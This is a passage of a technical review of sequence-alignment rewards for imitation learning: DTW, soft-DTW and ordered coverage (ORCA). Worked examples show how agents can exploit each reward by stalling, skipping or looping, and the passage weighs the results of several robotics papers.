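| States visited | Both ends fixed | Free end | Free start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
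| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Freeing the end keeps the penalty for reordering but removes the penalty for not finishing. An agent that never leaves 0 now gets a perfect score, as it did under the nearest-state reward. In practice it might score higher than an agent that attempts the task, because the first state is easy to match exactly and later states usually are not. Freeing the start as well removes the penalty for skipping the beginning, as the last row of the table shows.

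A reward based on DTW with a free end therefore needs some other incentive that makes the agent move forward.

### Training simulated animals

Researchers often use DTW only to evaluate results. In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) use it to score how closely their robots imitate a motion, but train the robots on other rewards. Fujii and colleagues instead include the DTW distance in the training reward. They simulate flies, newts and silkmoths, along with artificial agents that chase each other. They chose DTW over optimal transport because they wanted to preserve the order of events within each trajectory as well as the overall distribution of states.

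At each time step t, the reward is

R_t = R_t^touch − α min_j D(t,j)

The first term is 1 when a pursuing animal reaches its target (a female or, for silkmoths, the source of an odour) and 0 otherwise. The second is the open-ended DTW cost of everything the animal has done so far. The weight α ranges from 0.5 to 10 depending on the species and the stage of training. Fujii and colleagues used smaller values for flies and newts, whose longer and more complex paths lead to higher DTW costs.

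This reward subtracts the accumulated cost at every step, so an early error counts again at each later step. For the reordered agent, the smallest entries in the table's four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the penalties total 4 instead of 2. An animal that has made an error can also limit the repeated penalties by ending the episode sooner. But an animal that stands still on the first demonstrated state incurs no penalty, so only the touch reward gives it a reason to move.

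Fujii and colleagues compared this method with one that trains the agent to copy the demonstrated actions after aligning them in time. The results depended on the species:

- For newts, the DTW reward without pretraining reproduced the duration of episodes more closely.
- For flies, copying actions did better on duration and also ended up closer to the real paths. The fly dataset was the smallest, with 107 episodes, and Fujii and colleagues suggest that copying actions works better when data are scarce and the behaviour is brief.
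- For silkmoths and artificial agents, the differences between the two methods were mostly unclear.

Compared with copying actions, training on the DTW cost did not clearly lower the DTW distance from the real paths for any of the four. The animal tests are noisy, though, because the simulated animals still took a random action half the time.

Newts often pause during courtship, so a reward that does not penalize pauses suits them. The newts trained on the DTW reward reached the female less often, which Fujii and colleagues regard as a trade-off for more realistic movement. Stalling may partly explain the lower rate, but the comparison does not show which pauses were learned from real newts and which were simply not penalized.

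### Scoring a robot model against its own best attempts

*Trust Your Instincts* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies DTW to vision-language-action models, large networks that produce robot actions from camera images and a written instruction. The method continues to train such a model on its own attempts, without any signal of whether they succeeded. No demonstration is available at this stage, so the method selects one of the attempts to serve as the demonstration.

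For each instruction, the model makes eight attempts. The one to which it assigned the highest average log-probability becomes the expert for that round. The method also keeps a pool of up to five earlier experts. It then compares each attempt's sequence of actions with these experts, using DTW with both ends fixed, and converts the cost into a similarity:

similarity = 1 / (1 + D(M,T) / max(M,T))

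M and T are the lengths of the two sequences. The reward combines the similarity to the current expert with the highest similarity to an expert in the pool. A penalty for deviating too far from the original model helps keep training stable.

Each attempt receives a single undiscounted score, so a penalty at the end of the episode counts in full. But dividing by the length rewards stalling in another way. In the running example, the agent that never finishes has a DTW distance of 3 over 6 steps, for a similarity of 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. If it stands at 1 until step 125, the distance is still 3, but the similarity rises to 0.98. Chen and colleagues do not test for this. It would happen in their setting only if the robot could stall while still matching the expert's actions almost exactly.

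On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the method raised the average success rate of one model from 91.0 to 97.2 percent. A method that receives the true success signal reached 99.1 percent. On five two-armed tasks from another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, the average rose from 37.8 to 59.1 percent.

A separate check on 2,000 attempts by a different model supports the idea that DTW similarity is informative. Of the attempts selected as experts, 96 percent succeeded, compared with about 64 percent of all attempts. Among the other attempts, the success rate generally rose with DTW similarity to the experts.

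It is less clear how much of the gain comes from DTW. Chen and colleagues justify using it with an example in which matching two trajectories step by step gives a similarity of 0.69 and DTW gives 0.95, but they do not train a model with step-by-step matching for comparison.

The closest thing to a stalling result is a failure on the long LIBERO tasks, where training lowered the success rate from 17.3 to 11.0 percent for a model that had first learned from only one demonstration per task. Chen and colleagues looked at one batch of eight attempts and found that the most confident was one that ended early, while attempts that went further received lower scores. The fixed endpoint makes this worse, because when an attempt continues past the point where the expert stopped, DTW has to match the extra steps to the expert's last actions. However, the main cause was a bad choice of expert rather than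 DTW's freedom to match at any speed.

### Retrieving the right part of one demonstration

ReGIL, a method for learning from a single demonstration, uses subsequence DTW to compute a reward at every step. Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *ReGIL*, calculate it as follows:

1. Find the five demonstrated frames that look most similar to the agent's current frame, using a fixed image encoder.
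2. Take the latest of these five frames and ignore everything in the demonstration after it.
3. Match the agent's last five frames to any part of what remains, using subsequence DTW.
4. Divide the cost by five and make it negative.

The second step is meant to keep the agent from getting stuck on frames that look similar but represent no progress. The average success rate over two benchmarks was 42.5 percent when the method considered only the closest frame, and 50 percent when it considered three, five or ten. This does not show that the reward prevents stalling, because the same retrieval step also determines which demonstrated actions the robot copies early in training.

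The formula still gives the maximum reward to an agent that stops exactly on a demonstrated frame. The latest similar frame only limits how far into the demonstration the match can extend. The frame the agent stands on is among the five closest, so it falls within that limit, and subsequence DTW can match all five of the agent's recent frames to it with a total distance of zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that replays the demonstration perfectly receives the maximum reward at every step. The same is true of an agent that stops partway, a case they do not report testing.

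The short history also limits how much order the reward can enforce, as with TemporalOT's context cost. An agent that performs the second half of the demonstration before the first loses reward only in the four five-frame windows that span the point where the two halves meet.

ReGIL gets its forward motion mainly from the demonstrated actions. In an initial phase, the robot takes the demonstrator's action at the matched frame, and the method saves every successful episode. Later training rewards the agent for good alignment but also pulls it towards the actions in the saved episodes. This pull weakens over time until only the alignment reward guides the policy.

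Zhang and colleagues tested the reward separately by keeping the guided exploration and changing only the reward. A reward based on similarity to one retrieved frame did much worse than either the ReGIL reward or TemporalOT. The ReGIL reward did better than TemporalOT on Meta-World and about the same on LIBERO. It also has the practical advantage of using only past frames. The search and alignment take about 2 milliseconds per step, compared with about 30 for encoding the image.

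On a real robot arm, ReGIL learned to reach a target, insert a plug into a cup and open a box, with one demonstration and at most about an hour of practice per task. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of trials when the target was in its original position and in 80.0 percent when the position varied. Copying the actions from the saved successful episodes, without the DTW reward, succeeded in 96.7 and 68.3 percent respectively. With 60 trials per method in each setting, the difference between 80.0 and 68.3 percent could be due to chance (p = 0.144). The guided exploration made a larger difference, as the success rate with varying targets was 45.0 percent without it.

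## Soft-DTW: weighing all alignments instead of the best one

DTW bases the whole reward on the path through the cost matrix with the lowest total cost. A tiny change in the agent's behaviour can change which path that is, and when several paths tie, the program has to pick one arbitrarily. Soft-DTW instead averages over all paths and gives more weight to those with lower total cost. The reward then changes less abruptly with the agent's behaviour and still depends on the order of states, but the agent still loses little reward by stalling. Soft-DTW also introduces a bias, so a perfect copy of the demonstration may not get the best score.

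Cuturi and Blondel (2017) proposed soft-DTW for models that output time series. They wanted a loss (a number that training minimizes) that would tolerate differences in pace and have a usable gradient.

### The soft minimum

Soft-DTW replaces the minimum in DTW with a soft minimum:

min^γ(a_1, …, a_n) = −γ log( exp(−a_1/γ) + … + exp(−a_n/γ) )

Here γ is a positive smoothing parameter, not the discount factor. The soft minimum of 1 and 2 is 0.69 when γ = 1 and just under 1 when γ = 0.1. As γ approaches zero, the soft minimum approaches the ordinary minimum, and soft-DTW approaches DTW.

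The recurrence is the same as for DTW apart from this change:

R(i,j) = c(i,j) + min^γ{ R(i−1,j), R(i,j−1), R(i−1,j−1) }

The bottom right cell of the table then contains the soft minimum of the total costs of all paths, although the program never lists the paths.

The smallest useful example compares the sequence (0, 1) with itself. There are three paths. The direct one matches 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, at a cost of 0. The other two make a detour through a mismatched pair, at a cost of 1 each. With γ = 1, the soft-DTW value is

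−log(1 + e^(−1) + e^(−1)) = −log(1 + 2/e) ≈ −0.55

The soft-DTW value can be negative, unlike a distance, because each additional alignment path lowers it and long sequences have a huge number of paths. It can fall below the DTW cost by up to γ times the logarithm of the number of paths, which is about 216γ for two sequences of 125 frames.

### From an average alignment to a reward

To compute a reward for each step, we need to know how much each pair of states contributes. Soft-DTW gives every path a probability proportional to exp(−cost/γ). The expected alignment matrix E contains, for each pair (i, j), the probability that a random path includes it. In the two-step example, the direct path has a probability of 0.58 and each detour has 0.21, so E looks like this:

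| Agent's step | Demonstrated 0 | Demonstrated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, at 0 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Step 2, at 1 | 0.21 | 1 |

Cuturi and Blondel compute E with one backward pass through the finished table. E(i, j) is the probability that a random walk visits (i, j). The walk starts in the bottom right corner and repeatedly steps back to one of the three neighbours, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(−R/γ). For two sequences of 125 frames, the backward pass takes on the order of 16,000 operations, whereas an earlier recursion for the same average would take on the order of 244 million.

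E is also the gradient of the soft-DTW value with respect to the cost matrix. If the distance c(i,j) increases by a small amount, the value increases by E(i,j) times that amount. The gradient of DTW is the single best path, so it jumps whenever that path changes. Suppose the demonstration is (0, 1) and the agent visits 0, x, 1. If x moves from 0.49 to 0.51, DTW shifts all the weight of the middle step from the demonstrated 0 to the demonstrated 1. Soft-DTW with γ = 1 changes each weight by less than 0.01.

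If E takes the place of the transport plan in the general reward formula, each agent state receives

r_i = −Σ_j E(i,j) c(i,j)

In the two-step example, each step earns −0.21, while DTW would give each zero. The reward also no longer depends on how a program breaks ties, so with γ = 1 the reordered agent always gets the rewards −0.40, −1.08, −1.08 and −0.40.

These rewards do not add up to minus the soft-DTW value. Blondel, Mensch and Vert (2020), in *Differentiable Divergences Between Time Series*, split the value into two parts:

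soft-DTW = Σ_ij E(i,j) c(i,j) − γ H

H is the entropy of the path probabilities and is larger when many paths have similar probabilities. The per-step rewards include only the first part, the average cost of a path. In the two-step example, the average cost is 0.42 and the entropy is 0.98, which gives −0.55.

### Order and stalling

Every path in the average moves forward through both sequences, so soft-DTW still penalizes reordering. The table shows both quantities for the six agents, with γ = 1 and the demonstration (0, 1, 2, 3).

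| Agent | States visited | DTW cost | Soft-DTW value | Average path cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | −1.86 | 1.55 |
| Stalling, then finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | −2.43 | 2.03 |
| Skipping | 0, 1, 3, 3 | 1 | −1.25 | 2.11 |
| Reordered | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | −0.56 | 2.97 |
| Never finishing | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.16 | 4.48 |
| Looping | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 1.56 | 4.95 |

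Both columns rank the two agents that did the task above the other four, but they differ on pausing. Under the soft-DTW value, the agent that pauses beats the faithful one because its longer sequence has more low-cost paths. An agent that received minus this value at the end of each episode would therefore have an incentive to pause. The average path cost ranks the faithful agent above the one that pauses, but it puts the agent that pauses only just ahead of the one that skips a state.

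For the agent that never finishes, DTW can put the whole penalty of 3 on the last step. Soft-DTW gives the agent's six steps the rewards −0.16, −0.44, −0.21, −0.32, −0.89 and −2.45. The penalty starts a little earlier, but about three quarters of it falls on the last two steps, so discounting can still make the penalty negligible in a long episode.

A larger γ spreads the penalty over more steps, but it also makes the reward depend more on pace. When γ is much larger than the distances, all paths become about equally likely, and most of them stay near the diagonal. Of the 63 paths for two sequences of four states, 39 match the two second states to each other, and only one matches the agent's first state to the last demonstrated state. Very strong smoothing therefore works somewhat like the time window in TemporalOT, which also assumes equal speed.

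### Why a perfect copy may not get the best score

Suppose the distance in the two-step example is (x − y)² instead of |x − y|. The two distances are equal when each state is 0 or 1, so a perfect copy of (0, 1) still has a soft-DTW value of −0.55. But an agent that visits 0.2 and 0.8 has a lower, and therefore better, value of −0.64. Its average path cost is also slightly lower, at 0.41 compared with 0.42.

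This happens because soft-DTW gives some weight to matching the agent's first state with the demonstrated 1 as well as the demonstrated 0. Moving that state slightly towards 1 reduces its squared distance to 1 much more than it increases its squared distance to 0. The second state moves towards 0 for the same reason, so both states drift towards the middle. With |x − y|, a small move away from the exact match increases the weighted distance to that match by more than it reduces the weighted distance to the other state, so the exact copy keeps its advantage in this example.

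Blondel and colleagues prove that with squared Euclidean distance, identical sequences never minimise soft-DTW, however small γ is. Cosine distance is also flat near an exact match, so rewards based on encoded images probably have a similar bias. Blondel and colleagues note that the same effect removes noise from a sequence, which might help with a shaky demonstration. But an agent could also learn to stop just short of a switch it has to press.

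Their correction is the soft-DTW divergence. If S(x,y) is the soft-DTW value of the agent's sequence x and the demonstration y, the divergence is

D(x,y) = S(x,y) − ½ S(x,x) − ½ S(y,y)

This is the same kind of correction as the one for blurred optimal transport costs. A perfect copy now scores exactly 0, which is better than the 0.07 scored by the agent that visits 0.2 and 0.8. For two kinds of distance, one of which is |x − y| on a line, Blondel and colleagues prove that the divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical sequences. For squared Euclidean distance, they only conjecture that it is never negative, based on numerical tests. *Soft-MSM* (2026), which proposes a smooth version of another alignment measure, repeats the criticism of soft-DTW and presents the same remedy.

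The correction is awkward for imitation. If only identical sequences score zero, an agent that pauses must score worse than one that doesn't, even though DTW is designed to treat them alike. A sequence that repeats a state has many low-distance alignments with itself, so S(x,x) is strongly negative and subtracting half of it worsens the agent's score.

With γ = 1 and the distance |x − y|, the agent that stalls and then finishes has a divergence of 0.89. The agent that skips a state has 0.70, so it now ranks higher even though it failed the task. At γ = 0.5, the ranking is right again, with 0.56 for the agent that stalls and then finishes and 0.77 for the one that skips. The divergence heavily penalizes the agent that never finishes (4.37 at γ = 1), but because it scores the whole episode, it still doesn't apply that penalty when the stalling begins.

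Blondel and colleagues tested the divergence on 84 collections of time series by assigning each series to the class of its nearest neighbour. The divergence was at least 99 percent as accurate as plain soft-DTW on 87 percent of the collections, while plain soft-DTW was at least 99 percent as accurate as the divergence on 53 percent. A version that weights all paths equally did worse than DTW and even ordinary squared distance, so the amount of smoothing matters. The researchers chose γ separately for each collection from nine values between 0.0001 and 10,000. In reinforcement learning, a similar search would require training a new agent for every value.

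### What smoothing adds to reinforcement learning

Cuturi and Blondel argue for soft-DTW mainly because it is differentiable, but ordinary reinforcement learning does not use its gradient. A policy-gradient method tries actions, observes the rewards, and makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. It differentiates the policy's action probabilities and treats the reward as a plain number. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and some of them improve the policy by differentiating the critic's prediction. None of these methods requires computing how the reward would change if a frame were slightly different.

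Existing DTW rewards confirm that differentiability is unnecessary. Fujii and colleagues trained their simulated animals on the raw DTW cost with a standard method that learns the value of each action. *Learning Representative Trajectories of Dynamical Systems via Domain-Adaptive Imitation* (2023) goes further and reduces the DTW distance to a reward of +1 or −1. At each step, the agent receives +1 if a normalised distance between its trajectory so far and the same stretch of the demonstration is below a threshold, and −1 otherwise. That reward jumps at the threshold and has a gradient of zero everywhere else, yet an actor-critic method can still learn from it. (The method also smooths the distance exponentially, but this is not soft-DTW.)

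The possible benefit in reinforcement learning is more modest. Under soft-DTW, two nearly identical episodes get nearly identical rewards at each step, while under DTW the penalty can move from one step to another when the best path changes. The smoother rewards should be easier for a critic to predict. How much this helps has to be tested. γ must be large enough to smooth the jumps but small enough to preserve the order.

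The gradient is directly useful when the model itself outputs the sequence and training compares it with the demonstrated one. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (2024) describes soft-DTW as a loss for this purpose. It also describes soft-DTW as requiring less computation than DTW. This is misleading because both fill a table of the same size, and the gradient requires a second pass.

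That second, backward pass can be numerically unstable when γ is small, which is also when soft-DTW is closest to DTW. *SoftDTW-CUDA-Torch* (2026), a software library for graphics processors, addresses this instability in earlier implementations, along with their high memory use and their limit of 1,024 steps per sequence. The instability can also affect the per-step reward, because computing E requires the backward pass.

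### A soft-DTW reward with a progress bonus

The most direct test of soft-DTW as a reward is *Time Your Rewards*, a 2024 workshop project at Cornell University in which Wang, Huey and colleagues train agents from a single video demonstration. Standard image encoders give noisy rewards, so the team fine-tunes the encoder using state information and adds an estimate of its uncertainty. Some tasks also require subgoals in a specific order, so the team replaces optimal transport with soft-DTW.

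To reduce reward hacking, they also add a cumulative bonus that depends on the agent's progress at each time step, and they call the combination SDTW+. The bonus rewards progress immediately, which addresses the weakness that smoothing does not fix.

Its size can be quite small. In the earlier example of an agent with 40 imperfect steps left, standing still had an advantage of about 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose now that every step earns an extra 0.001 for each further demonstrated frame that the agent has reached. Over those 40 steps, the discounted bonus for moving on is about 0.09, so finishing the task becomes the better choice. (This is an illustration of the principle, not Wang and colleagues' formula.)

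A progress bonus can also create new ways to cheat. An agent that skips part of the demonstration reaches later frames sooner and collects more of the bonus, so the penalty for poor matches has to be large enough to discourage skipping. If the encoder mistakes an early frame for a late one, the agent may receive credit for progress it has not made. Wang and colleagues list a theoretical analysis of reward hacking under different sequence-matching rewards as future work.

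Wang and colleagues report that SDTW+ led to higher success rates and stable training. This is encouraging but weak evidence for soft-DTW itself, because SDTW+ combines the smoothing with the bonus. If agents stalled under plain soft-DTW, the bonus could account for most of the improvement. Several of the same researchers later moved to ordered coverage, and Huey and colleagues' main Meta-World comparison includes DTW but not soft-DTW.

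### Soft-DTW as a training loss for robot actions

*SURE* is a method for training vision-language-action models by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The model outputs a chunk of several actions at once, and training compares each chunk with the demonstrated one. The usual comparison, action by action, penalizes a model that makes the right movement slightly earlier or later than the demonstrator. Zhang, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *SURE*, therefore add a soft-DTW loss:

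1. Add up the actions in each chunk, leaving out the gripper command, so that entry i contains the total movement up to step i.
2. Compute the squared distances between the model's running totals and the demonstrator's.
3. Compute the soft-DTW divergence from these distances.
4. Add the distance between the two final totals, so that the model also has to complete the movement.

The method keeps the action-by-action loss, so it relaxes the demand for exact timing without removing it. During training, γ decreases from a large initial value, which makes the matching less smooth and more precise. The gradient is useful here because it indicates how each predicted action should change. Discounting does not hide an error at the end of the chunk, and the fourth step penalizes a model that stops short.

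On LIBERO-Spatial, one of LIBERO's simulated task suites, the full SURE method succeeded in 99.0 percent of trials, compared with 97.4 percent without soft-DTW. SURE also has a new output network that treats neighbouring action values as related. Without that network, the success rate was 96.8 percent with soft-DTW and 94.4 percent without it. Soft-DTW therefore added 1.6 percentage points with the new network and 2.4 without it.

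If each version had 500 trials, as is usual for this suite, the two versions with soft-DTW failed 21 times in total and the two without it failed 41 times. That difference is probably too large to come from chance in the trials alone. But the results come from one random seed, so they do not show how much the success rate varies between training runs. The divergence and the loss on the final totals also share one weight in the training objective, so removing the soft-DTW part probably removed both. Some of the gain may therefore come from the requirement to end in the right place.

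Zhang, Choo and colleagues also tested the method on six tasks with a real robot arm, using 50 demonstrations per task from several operators who moved at different speeds. Its average success rate was 57.5 percent, compared with 41.7 percent for an existing method with the same underlying model. Tolerance for differences in pace should help most under these conditions, but the two methods differed in both output network and loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The existing method did better at pouring water, with 55 percent against 40, though 20 trials per task are too few to conclude much about individual tasks.

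## Ordered coverage: counting a state only after the ones before it

Ordered coverage (ORCA) rewards the agent at every step, based on how well it has followed the demonstration in order so far and how close it is now to the last demonstrated state. An agent that stops partway loses reward from that moment on, whereas under DTW and soft-DTW most of the penalty comes at the end of the episode. An agent that pauses or takes a detour loses only the time it spends doing so. Huey and colleagues designed the method for learning from a single video whose pace differs from the agent's, and on such videos it did much better than OT, TemporalOT and DTW. Its main weakness is that an agent gets partial credit for coming near a demonstrated state, which can make skipping the state worthwhile.

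### How coverage accumulates

ORCA starts from the usual cost matrix. It converts each distance d(t,j), between the agent's state at step t and demonstrated state j, into a number between 0 and 1:

P(t,j) = exp(−λ d(t,j))

An exact match gives 1. With λ = 1, which Huey and colleagues use in their experiments, a distance of 1 gives 0.37 and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. They interpret P(t,j) as the probability that the agent occupies subgoal j at step t, but these numbers are not calibrated to real frequencies, so it is safer to read them as scores.

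The method then fills in a second table, C. The entry C(t,j) is the coverage, which measures how well the agent has visited the first j demonstrated states in order by step t:

C(t,j) = max{ C(t−1,j), C(t,j−1) · P(t,j) }

C(t−1,j) is the coverage from the previous step, so coverage never falls. The product is the coverage of the states before j times the current match to state j. If the agent has covered the earlier states badly, it gets little credit for state j, however exact the match. For the first demonstrated state, coverage is the best match so far.

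With T′ demonstrated states, the reward at step t is

r_t = C(t,T′−1) · P(t,T′)

The last state is treated differently because a robot usually has to stay at the goal once it arrives. If the reward were C(t,T′), an agent could reach the last state once, leave, and keep collecting the full reward. Because the formula includes the current match P(t,T′), the reward drops as soon as the agent leaves.

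For the reordered agent, which visits 0, 2, 1, 3 when the demonstration is (0, 1, 2, 3), the calculation with λ = 1 looks like this:

| Agent's step | Coverage up to 0 | Coverage up to 1 | Coverage up to 2 | Current match to 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, at 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Step 2, at 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.135 |
| Step 3, at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.050 |
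| Step 4, at 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.368 |

At step 2, the agent is exactly at 2, but it has only come within one unit of 1, so its coverage up to 2 is 0.37. It visits 1 at step 3, but this coverage would rise only if the agent then returned to 2, which it never does.

A program can compute each reward from the steps taken so far, and nothing the agent does later changes it. This removes the second problem that Fu and colleagues found in OT, where the reward for a step depends on the rest of the episode. (In the robot-arm tasks the distances average over three consecutive frames, so there the program has to wait for two more.)

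### The difference from dynamic time warping

Multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents, so coverage is also the solution to a matching problem. A lemma of Huey and colleagues, applied once for each demonstrated state, gives

C(t,j) = exp(−λ · D)

where D is the smallest total distance when each of the first j demonstrated states has one match among the agent's states up to step t, and the matches never go backwards.

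This is close to DTW, but DTW has to match every agent state to something, while ORCA can leave agent states unmatched. An agent that visits 0, 5, 1, 2, 3 has a DTW cost of 4 because of its detour to 5, but it still reaches full coverage under ORCA. ORCA therefore agrees with the earlier test of order and coverage, which also allows detours. It is more lenient than that test only about pauses in the demonstration, since one agent state can match several identical frames.

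Leaving states unmatched also solves the problem with the demonstration (0, 1, 5), where an agent that can move only one unit per step had the same DTW cost whether it walked to 5 or stayed at 1. Over six steps, the agent now earns a total reward of 1.57 if it walks to 5 and 0.09 if it stays at 1.

ORCA also keeps the demonstration's end fixed at every step, not only at the end of the episode. An agent halfway through a perfect imitation has to match the whole second half to states it has already visited, so its reward is low until it gets further, and stalling immediately loses reward. In the earlier example of an agent with 40 imperfect steps left, DTW favored standing still. Under ORCA, the mismatches of 0.01 per step multiply the reward at the goal by exp(−0.4), or 0.67, and the agent receives this reduced reward at every step it spends there.

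### Rewards in the running example

| Agent | States visited | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.368 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Skipping | 0, 1, 3, 3 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.79 |
| Reordered | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0.002 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.368 | 0.56 |
| Looping | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.12 |

The faithful agent has by far the highest total. At step 2, however, the reordered agent earns more than twice as much reward (0.135 compared with 0.050). It has jumped ahead to state 2, which is closer to the goal, and the partial credit for state 1 is enough to give it the higher reward at that step. The faithful agent overtakes it only at step 3.

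Because the rewards are positive and continue at the goal, an agent also earns more by finishing sooner. The remaining agents need six steps, so a fair comparison lets the shorter ones stay where they ended:

| States visited | Did the task? | Total | Discounted total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | yes | 3.42 | 2.32 |
| 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | no | 1.524 | 1.07 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | yes | 1.520 | 0.96 |
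| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | no | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The agent that skips state 2 and waits at the goal earns slightly more than the agent that visits every state but finishes late, and discounting widens the gap. With one more step, the late agent would have the higher undiscounted total, because it would earn 1 at that step and the skipping agent only 0.37.

### What the two propositions cover

Huey and colleagues support their argument that ORCA enforces both order and coverage with two propositions. Each compares two nearly identical trajectories at a single step t.

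- **Order.** One agent reaches subgoal j at step t without having reached subgoal j−1. The other does the same, except that it reached j−1 before step t. The other agent then earns more at step t.
- **Coverage.** Both agents are at subgoal j−1. At step t, one stays there and the other moves closer to subgoal j than either has been before. The agent that moves then earns more at step t.

The proposition about order holds as long as the extra visit does not replace one that the agent also needed. An agent that visits 1, 2, 1, 3 reaches 1 before 2, as the proposition requires, but it skips 0 to do so. At step 2 it earns 0.135, the same as the reordered agent that visits 0, 2, 1, 3.

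The proposition about coverage has a larger gap. Suppose the demonstration is (2, 0, 3, 4) and the agent is at 2. Staying there for another step earns 0.0067, while moving to 0 earns only 0.0009. The proof shows that the move raises the coverage of the next subgoal. But the reward also depends on how well the agent's current state matches the last demonstrated state, and moving to 0 worsens that match. The same thing can happen when a robot has to turn away from an object to fetch a tool. Over a whole episode, the detour 2, 0, 3, 4 still earns more than the shortcut 2, 3, 4, 4 (1.38 against 0.33), but the agent has to learn to accept a lower reward first.

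Even where the propositions hold, they do not rank all trajectories by return. Training maximises the discounted sum of rewards, and the agents it compares usually differ in many steps. When they do, a trajectory with a gap can have a higher return than a complete one, as in the six-step example.

### Results on sped-up videos

The main experiment uses ten Meta-World tasks: the nine from Fu and colleagues, plus closing a door. Each agent learned from one video of a scripted policy, with the video sped up five to ten times after its first fifth. Huey and colleagues trained each method three times per task, for a million steps each time. The full ORCA method pretrains on the TemporalOT reward for the first half of those steps, then trains on ordered coverage for the second half.

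They also wrote a simple baseline that tracks one subgoal at a time. When the agent's score for the current subgoal exceeds 0.90, the baseline moves on to the next. The reward is the number of completed subgoals plus the score for the current one. Like ORCA, the baseline enforces order, but it uses a strict threshold instead of ORCA's gradual gate.

The scores below are normalised returns, meaning the number of steps at which the task is solved divided by the expert's number. An agent that solves the task sooner than the expert can score above 1.

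| Task | Threshold heuristic | TemporalOT | ORCA without pretraining | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Door-close | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Door-open | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Window-open | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Lever-pull | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Hand-insert | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Push | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
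| Stick-push | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 1.25 |
| Door-lock | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

OT averaged 0.04 and DTW 0.01. RoboCLIP, which compares whole videos with a pretrained network and gives a reward only at the last step, failed on every task.

ORCA's advantage over the matching methods is far too large to be noise, since the standard error of its average is about 0.04. In their abstract, Huey and colleagues report a 4.5-fold improvement over the best frame-level matching method, which is the ratio of 0.50 to 0.11. That comparison leaves out the threshold heuristic, which scored higher than TemporalOT. The improvement over the heuristic is about threefold.

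A hand-written heuristic of a few lines beat every matching method on these videos, which suggests that tracking progress matters more here than the details of the matching. If the agent cannot match some frame closely enough, the heuristic never moves on to the next one, whereas ORCA only lowers the later rewards. This difference may explain much of ORCA's lead.

Five tasks account for about 90 percent of ORCA's average. On the other five, ORCA never scores above 0.28, so ordered coverage often fails too. The measure also favours speed, so an agent that opened the door ten steps before the end of every episode would score low despite always succeeding. TemporalOT's lower score may therefore come partly from agents succeeding slowly rather than failing, although they often did run out of time.

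### Original speed, random speeds and a humanoid

With the videos at their original speed, the order of the methods changes:

| Method | Average normalised return |
|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.57 |
| OT | 0.47 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.33 |
| Threshold heuristic | 0.26 |
| DTW | 0.21 |

With the slower videos, ORCA needs pretraining, which made almost no difference to the average on the sped-up ones. Without it, ORCA falls behind even plain OT and scores zero on Door-open, Basketball and Stick-push. ORCA without pretraining scored 1.60 on Door-open with the sped-up video, which has far fewer frames and therefore fewer factors in the product.

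Huey and colleagues also tested random changes of pace on Door-open, Window-open and Lever-pull. They divided each video into five equal segments, then either sped up one or three of them by a factor of 2 to 10 or slowed them down by a factor of 2 to 6. They sorted the videos into low and high misalignment by how much the segment lengths varied. ORCA outperformed TemporalOT in every group, and TemporalOT did much worse with any misalignment. They trained each method only once on each altered video, but used the same random seed for both.

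ORCA's performance also dropped more on the slowed-down videos than on the sped-up ones. Huey and colleagues blame the poor starting policy from TemporalOT and the image distances, since the failed agents made the right general motions but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object.

Judging from the formula, pauses in the demonstration may also contribute. A pause leaves the reward unchanged only if the agent matches the paused frame exactly. If its best match to that frame scores 0.95 and the frame appears 30 times, the pause multiplies the reward by 0.95^30, or about 0.21. With the same score, a frame that appears once reduces the reward by only 5 percent. The demonstrator's pace therefore still affects how much each state counts, even though the agent can move at any speed.

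The remaining experiment trains a simulated humanoid to take four arm poses without falling over. Each video has ten frames, which interpolate between the starting pose and the final one. An episode lasts 120 steps, and the score is the number of steps at which the humanoid is standing with its arms close to the final pose.

| Pose | OT | TemporalOT | ORCA without pretraining | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
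| Left arm up | 5.4 | 5.3 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
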